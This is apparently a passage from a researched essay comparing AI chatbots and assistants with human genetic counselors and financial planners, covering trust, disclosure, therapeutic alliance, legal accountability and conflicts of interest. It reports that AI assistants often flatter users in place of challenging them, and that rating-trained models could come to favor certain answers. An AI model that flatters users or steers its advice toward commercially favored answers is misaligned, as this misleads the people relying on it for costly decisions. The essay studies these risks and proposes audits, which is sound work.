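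The drop in concerns is just as hard to interpret. The platform may have settled some worries, or parents who used it may have thought they were expected to have none left. Parents chose whether to use it, so users and non-users could also have differed from the start. Among parents who answered a survey, users were more inclined to seek information under stress.

When asked later, 29 of the 35 users who answered said the platform had given them enough information to decide without counseling. Of the six who still needed a counselor, two had unanswered questions, two had a complicated medical situation, and two gave no reason. One father had found the platform overwhelming and left it to his wife. A system that decides who can skip counseling would therefore need to check with both parents.

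### Chatbots that use language models

Unlike the BRIDGE script, a language model can follow up on an unexpected answer, but trials with real clients are still scarce. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example, a pilot at the Rutgers Cancer Institute in New Jersey. The chatbot, Alex, used GPT-4 but drew its answers from material that clinical experts had checked. The researchers randomly assigned 28 cancer survivors to use Alex or to receive a letter recommending an appointment with a counselor.

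The researchers compared the two groups on decisional conflict and regret as well as uptake. Conflict and regret are closer to what clients care about, but the pilot was meant to prepare for a larger trial, and with 28 people a difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Because the researchers compared Alex with a letter, the pilot also can't show whether Alex does as well as a counselor.

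User feedback can lead designers to remove a chatbot's questions about goals, as happened with Alex. Fourteen people tried an early version, and some disliked being asked repeatedly whether they should be tested. The designers replaced questions about whether people wanted testing or were worried with a statement that testing was "highly recommended", based on the person's risk. That is defensible for people whose cancer treatment might depend on the result, and it probably saves time, but it removes an opening for someone to say they don't want to know. Other testers found Alex too forceful, so the designers added directions for reaching a counselor and an option to take more time.

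Other studies have tested what models know. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including ChatGPT-5.2, on thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. All four answered more than 90% of the single-choice and true-or-false questions correctly. *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results* describes a GPT-4 chatbot for people who have just learned they have a raised risk. Experts, rather than clients, rated its answers. *An Underexplored Frontier*, a review by Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026), found 12 studies of language models for educating and communicating with patients who have rare diseases. Most used prepared questions and scored the answers for accuracy. A model could do very well on such a test without asking a client how they would use the result.

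A larger planned trial will compare a prenatal chatbot with in-person counseling among 1,470 people and is due to finish in March 2029, according to BiotechHunter's *Prenatal Genetics Chatbot Trial*. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, only 18 of 204 counselors and students used genetics chatbots or recommended them to patients, most often to inform relatives about a test result.

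### Dividing the work

The evidence supports having software give the standard explanation, send reminders, and answer questions about cost and delivery. Software can do this outside office hours, and clients seem to learn from it. Whitney Espinel, a counselor who worked on BRIDGE, suggested to OncLive (2025) that chatbots take over some of the work before a test, leaving counselors to interpret results. Rutgers divides the work similarly. A counselor tells people if they carry a harmful variant, while others can get their results by mail or email.

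That arrangement suits a test most people would want once they understood it, but it suits the woman at risk of Huntington's disease much less well, because her hardest decision comes before the test. For tests like hers, a clinic should offer a counselor from the start, with software available for background information. For cancer tests like those in BRIDGE, it could start with the chatbot and refer clients who need more help to a counselor.

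Waiting for clients to ask for a counselor will miss some who want one. Only eight people in BRIDGE's chatbot group asked. The researchers took this as a sign that people accepted the chatbot. They may be right, but clients often fail to raise things that matter to them. What clients say in surveys isn't a reliable guide either. The National Society of Genetic Counselors (2025) reported that 127 of 135 interviewed clients would prefer not to use a chatbot, but all 135 had seen a counselor and were answering a hypothetical question.

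A chatbot should therefore offer a conversation with a person when the client seems to be having difficulty. The clearest sign is the answer "I'm not sure yet". Another is a typed question about the client's own health or a relative, though an assistant can handle questions about price. A client who reads topic after topic without deciding, or says yes and then doesn't order the test, may also want a call. The caller should ask what the client is thinking about and not treat the delay as a mistake.

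This would still save counselors a lot of time. If they called every BRIDGE client who finished the chat and was unsure or had typed a question, they would speak to between 68 and 109 of the 391 who finished (17% to 28%), depending on how many were in both groups.

The chatbot should explain why it is offering a call with a counselor. It might write to the client who asked about their husband, "A counselor could talk with you about your husband's family as well as your own. Would you like a call? I can pass on what you've told me so you don't have to repeat it." BRIDGE already saved each chat in the patient's medical record. The counselor should read the chat but still ask what the client wants from the call, because the question they typed may not be their main one.

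These signs would miss a client who clicks "yes" quickly for a reason she hasn't thought through. The chatbot could ask one open question before its last question: "If the test showed a raised risk, what would you do, and who would you have to tell?" A client who writes "more screening, and I'd tell my brother" can probably go ahead, but if she writes only "I'd have to call my sister," a counselor should contact her before the kit arrives. A language model could tell those two replies apart, but no published trial seems to have tested whether it would do so reliably. Researchers could add the question for a random half of clients and ask everyone a year later whether they were glad of their decision.

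## What depends on trust in a person

A clinic that passes hesitant clients from a chatbot to a counselor assumes that a person can do more for them. Trust is the usual name for what the counselor adds. The word covers several things, and software may provide some without the others.

| Part of trust | What the client has to do | Techniques that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say something embarrassing or risky | "What else?", life-planning questions |
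| Contradiction | Accept a challenge, or challenge the advisor | The budget test, imagining each outcome, playback |
| The bond | Feel that the advisor is on their side | Long interviews, reflecting both sides |
| Knowledge built up over years | Let the advisor remember and compare | Yearly reviews, checking goals against past behavior |
| Answerability | Rely on the advice for a costly decision | Signing a brief or an investment policy statement |

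A client needs hardly any trust in a person to use a master list, since they can tick "not becoming a burden on my family" without explaining it to anybody. Such trust may also matter little for a fairly standard decision, since clients in BRIDGE completed genetic tests about as often with a chatbot as with a counselor.

### Telling an advisor something embarrassing

*It's Only a Computer* (2014) reports the best-known experiment on disclosure to machines. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 people to answer health-screening questions from an animated woman on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the character, and others that a person in another room was watching and choosing her lines. In both groups, a computer actually controlled her in some sessions and a person did in the rest.

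Among the 154 participants left after exclusions, those who believed a computer ran the character reported less fear of judgment (average score 16.5, versus 18.6) and less effort to make a good impression (56.3, versus 59.8). Who really ran the character made no difference to either score. Lucas and colleagues (2014) also reported that observers rated the people who believed in the computer as more willing to disclose. Self-reports and observers' ratings can't show whether participants' answers were true, although USC, the researchers' university, announced that people had been more honest about their symptoms.

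The experiment compared a computer with a hidden stranger. One participant complained about the people listening in: "I don't even know these people." A client knows the planner she has seen for ten years, so the result doesn't mean that she would tell a machine more than she tells him.

Experiments with language models have given mixed results. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had German students exchange answers to personal questions, such as what they value most in a friendship. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, using some written by people and some by PaLM 2, an early Google model. Students who believed their partner was an AI wrote answers about 8% shorter and felt less close to their partner. But they disclosed just as much, judging by how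 often they used words about themselves, their emotions and their social lives.

Among students who believed their partner was human, those who read the model's answers disclosed slightly more than those who read real people's answers. The model's answers were more revealing, which probably encouraged the students to reveal more themselves. A counselor can mention her own sister to get a client talking about his, but an assistant would have to invent one, as the model in this experiment did.

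Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found that people were less willing to confide in a machine. Their 373 participants only imagined a mental health consultation, which ended with a question about whether they saw or heard things that others don't, so nobody had to reveal anything real. Average willingness to disclose was 4.8 for a doctor met face to face, 4.2 for a doctor on a screen and 3.9 for a chatbot. The difference between the doctor on a screen and the chatbot was not significant, and it is hard to interpret because people in the on-screen doctor group mostly agreed that they had been chatting with a machine (5.1 out of 7 on average).

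According to Mother Jones' *All Too Human* (2026), researchers at a Dutch music festival in 2019 asked nearly 300 visitors to type a secret to either a simple chatbot or a priest, who was really a scientist. People revealed real secrets that were equally intimate in both groups, including some about infidelity or sexual abuse. Visitors trusted the priest more but felt less fear of judgment from the chatbot.

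These two feelings could explain why the experiments disagree. If shame holds a client back, a machine may help. Participants who kept a diary with an AI system in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) said they told it things they would not normally tell other people, partly to avoid bothering friends. A respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) wrote that "AI is not people so it's easier." In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents felt at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as their finances with an AI interviewer as with a human one. A client ashamed of her credit card debt might therefore be more willing to type the figure to an AI than to say it to a planner.

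Feeling comfortable doesn't guarantee a full answer. Five of the 15 people in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* were more willing to share because they didn't feel observed, but others gave shallower answers because nobody was there to explain things to. The subject may also matter more than the listener. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) describes three experiments in which a total of 114 people answered personal questions from a person, a robot and a smart speaker. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that such comparisons found no significant difference in the themes people talked about.

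People can also tell a machine too much. *Disclose with Care* (2026) found this in chatbot interviews with 188 people on a sensitive topic. Letting people edit the transcript afterwards, with help from an AI, reduced the identifying details they gave away without making the interviews less useful. A chatbot that collects information for a genetic counselor could also let the client edit its note before sending it. The client might keep the line about not speaking to her sister and delete the sister's name.

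### Challenging a goal or a reason

Some challenges need little trust because the client can check them. If an assistant tells the school's board that its rooms will cost $4 million more than it has, the board can redo the sum. But Kate, the teenager at risk of Huntington's disease, could not check whether she would live life to the full without a test result. When the counselor asked her about it, she had to trust that the question was meant to help her, not to put her off the test.

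AI assistants often flatter users instead of challenging them, and warning users about this doesn't seem to be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a flattering model while a warning label stayed above the chat. The labels changed how people saw the model but not how much it influenced them.

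Users may be fairly receptive to an assistant that does object, provided it gives good reasons. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. This is more encouraging than the earlier finding that people tended to adopt whichever moral advice ChatGPT gave them.

Neither experiment compares the same challenge from a person and from a machine. Researchers could do this with Kleinert and colleagues' method by giving clients one written objection to their own retirement plan, telling half that it came from a planner and half from an assistant, and counting how many in each group revised the plan. Since the students wrote less to a partner they thought was an AI, clients might also dismiss an assistant's objection more easily.

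In playback, the client has to contradict the advisor to correct a wrong summary, and this may be easier with a machine. A client may not want to tell a friendly planner that he has misunderstood her, but she has less reason to worry about offending an assistant. She could also ask an assistant to help her explain to the planner what is wrong with his summary. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that the patients used language models to negotiate decisions with their clinicians, among other things.

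### Measuring the bond

Researchers usually measure the bond between advisor and client as part of the working alliance. The standard questionnaire is the Working Alliance Inventory, based on a theory the psychologist Edward Bordin published in 1979. *Effectiveness of Telepsychotherapy Versus Face-to-Face Psychological Intervention for Perinatal Anxiety* describes the therapist's version as 36 statements to rate from 1 (never) to 7 (always). They cover agreement on goals, agreement on the tasks needed to reach them, and emotional bond and trust. Because two of the three parts concern agreement, an advisor can score fairly well without being especially close to the client.

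Genetic counselors begin to build this alliance through contracting, which is harder when they and the client don't share a language. In *The impact of language discordance on genetic counselors' ability*, 45 counselors rated their most recent session with an interpreter and their most recent one without. They gave themselves an average of 21.0 out of 25 for contracting with an interpreter and 23.3 without. They also found the interpreted conversations more rigid and one-sided. They tended to rate their contracting higher when a session felt more conversational.

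The counselors rated themselves, and the study didn't ask clients for their views. Nearly all the sessions without an interpreter were within the past week, compared with fewer than half of the interpreted ones, so the counselors may have remembered the two kinds of session differently. The study also measured contracting, not the alliance itself. Still, it suggests that clients raise and revise their concerns through easy back-and-forth, which matters because many do revise them. The paper cites research on genetic counseling for psychiatric disorders in which almost 20% of clients changed their minds after the opening about what they wanted to discuss.

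Trust in the interpreter also seemed to matter. Counselors who had more trust in their interpreter reported that their sessions were more conversational. A chatbot that interviews clients and sends the counselor a summary would also be a go-between, and a counselor who doubts the summary might repeat every question. But current models can converse in many languages, so a client could use one to work out her concerns in her own language before the session.

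On questionnaires about the therapeutic alliance, chatbots score about as well as therapists. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, reports averages of 3.4 out of 5 for the whole alliance and 3.8 for the bond, close to the figures for therapy with a person. In *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, users reported a strong bond with a chatbot called Clare within three to five days. In *Anna vs. Judith*, which compared two kinds of AI-delivered therapy, the alliance was already high in the first week and rose only slightly by the fourth. Since users can give a chatbot high scores within a week, the questionnaires probably capture little of the kind of trust a client develops in a planner over ten years.

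A stronger alliance seems to go with better results. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to an AI program, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Anxiety fell more in the AI group than in either other group. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the program used it more and improved more, though they may have warmed to it because they were getting better. In *AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot*, Welstead (2025) reports a similar link in feedback from 4,000 users of a mental health app, but it is again unclear which came first.

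*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that students in the trial rated the program as just as warm and professional as the group therapists. But the group therapists were a weak comparison, because group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, and a therapist running a group has less time for each person. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes the program.

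These studies measured symptoms, not whether clients voiced more of their goals. *Clients' and genetic counselors' perceptions of empathy in Japan* comes closer to measuring that, although its ten clients were students playing a role. One found it easy to say what worried her after the counselor summarised what she had said and asked about her concerns. Another felt something inside her becoming clearer as the counselor asked about the background. An assistant can ask these questions and write these summaries, but the counselors, who met the clients by video, also watched for changes in them. A counselor who sees a client stop talking and look up can wait, whereas a text assistant receives nothing until the client sends another message.

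A strong bond with an assistant may make people less willing to see a person. Dolan reports that students who used the AI program became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. Fortune (2026) describes a four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults in which talking to chatbots seemed to go better than talking to a person would have, but may have left people lonelier. If a clinic relies on a chatbot to pass difficult cases to a counselor, making the chatbot as likeable as possible could mean that fewer clients accept the counselor's call.

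### What an advisor learns over the years

A planner who has known a client for ten years may remember that she sold her shares in a panic during the last crash, although she now calls herself a confident investor. Advisors use this kind of knowledge in yearly reviews. An assistant with long-term memory can store more of it than a planner can. For instance, the assistant needs last year's answer about risk to ask why this year's is different. Asking that question improved the advice in Bakshi and colleagues' experiment.

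Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested how memory affects the relationship. They had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. For one group, the model received summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it received a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, which all participants had filled in beforehand. For the third, it received no personal information.

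People felt closer to the model with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups, so familiarity mattered more than being remembered. But memory may have changed what people said. The amount of personal information in their messages rose faster in the group with memory, even though this group didn't report more intimate conversations. This group also accepted somewhat more of the model's plausible suggestions in a separate task at the end. Both results come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so they could be due to chance. If they hold up, an assistant with memory would draw out more personal information without users noticing, which would help it learn what they want but make it harder for them to control what they share.

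By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues think the conversations made people less comfortable with human advisors, except in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary. They suggest that a chatbot working from a form seems more like a machine and less like a replacement for a person. But every group talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how people would have felt without one. It also lasted only five days, which is far too short to reproduce a relationship with a planner.

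People are often wrong about their own reasons, but an assistant with access to a user's accounts may find records of what the user did. An assistant that can read the calendar and bank statements of the client with the ill mother could see when she visits her mother and what the train costs.

But records show what people did under the limits they faced, not what they wanted. An assistant that saw a visit every other Sunday in her calendar might conclude that two visits a month are enough for her, when the problem is that her job leaves no time for more. It should ask her about such a pattern. Access also makes mistakes more serious, since an assistant that can move money can act on a wrong goal before the client sees it. And the records contain information about her mother and her partner, who may not have agreed to share it.

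### Who answers for the advice

If a human advisor gets it wrong, the law sets out what they owed the client. In the United States, a registered investment adviser has a fiduciary duty, so they must act in the client's best interest and either remove or fully disclose conflicts of interest. Financial planners don't always work under this duty. Someone who sells investments through a brokerage follows a separate rule, which covers each recommendation but usually not the years that follow.

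Genetic counselors have a duty of confidentiality. American health privacy law limits what their clinics can do with the information clients give them, although a court can sometimes order its release. This protection helps counselors find out what clients want. The client who hasn't spoken to her sister for four years can explain why without worrying that the clinic will tell her sister.

The legal position of AI advice in late 2026 depends largely on who provides it. A regulated firm can't escape its duties by using software, as the European rules on investment advice make clear. Other businesses can be liable too. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has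 stopped companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A user who consults a general assistant alone has less protection. The company behind it usually isn't a registered investment adviser, so it doesn't owe her a planner's duty of loyalty, and it typically tells users in its terms not to rely on the assistant in place of a professional. She could still sue for negligence or under consumer protection law, but courts have decided few such cases. New European Union rules on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help someone whose assistant recommended the wrong portfolio.

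What she types is also less protected. American health privacy law generally doesn't apply when people use a consumer assistant on their own. In 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for about four months.

An assistant can draft a brief or an investment policy statement, but improving the model won't make anyone accountable for the draft. A company has to accept that responsibility, for example by registering as an investment adviser. Its AI product could then offer clients as much legal protection as a human firm does. Until that happens, a client about to commit her savings has good reason to have a planner check the plan and take responsibility for it.

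### When trust is misplaced

A client can trust an advisor who doesn't deserve it. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent people trained to pose as clients to financial advisors. Some played clients who were chasing funds that had recently done well, a mistake that can earn an advisor money. Others played clients who held a lot of their employer's stock, a mistake that doesn't benefit the advisor. A third group presented a sensible mix of cheap index funds. The advisors tended to encourage the clients who were chasing returns. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to the clients with index funds.

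The audit used clients the advisors had never met, so it doesn't show how advisors treat people they have known for years. Advisors may also believe in what they sell, since Linnainmaa and colleagues found that they typically invest their own money the same way they advise clients to. But a client loses as much from an honest mistake as from dishonest advice, and trusting the advisor makes her less likely to notice either.

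A conflict of interest can also discourage an advisor from finding out what a client wants. If a client asks for last year's best fund, a good planner would ask what the money is for, but an advisor who earns more from the sale has a reason not to ask. The advisor's warmth would not solve this problem, and could make it worse if it made the client feel that the question was unnecessary.

Companies that make assistants have some comparable incentives. Most of them want users to keep coming back, and users tend to give higher ratings to models that flatter them. Participants in one laboratory study preferred a livelier assistant that gave them worse advice. Advertising brings these companies' incentives closer to those of an advisor on commission. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, saying the ads would not influence its answers, while Anthropic said it would keep Claude free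 of ads. A company that took a share of each purchase its assistant arranged would have almost the same conflict of interest as the advisors in the audit.

Unlike an advisor on commission, an AI company paid by subscription earns the same whichever fund its user buys. The advisor also knows how much each sale pays, whereas a model trained on users' ratings could learn to favor certain answers without anyone at the company intending it.

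However, assistants are much easier to audit than human advisors. Mullainathan and colleagues had to train people and send them to appointments. In an afternoon, a researcher could ask an assistant for advice on behalf of a thousand invented clients who hold cheap index funds, and check how often it suggests something more expensive. Repeating the test after the company introduces advertisements would show whether the answers had changed.

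Memory and account access will make these audits harder. An invented client has no five-year history of conversations and no linked bank account, so an outside researcher can't easily see how an assistant treats someone who has both. The assistant's company could run the test on copies of real accounts with the users' permission, but unless it let outsiders run the test, it would be checking itself for a conflict of interest.
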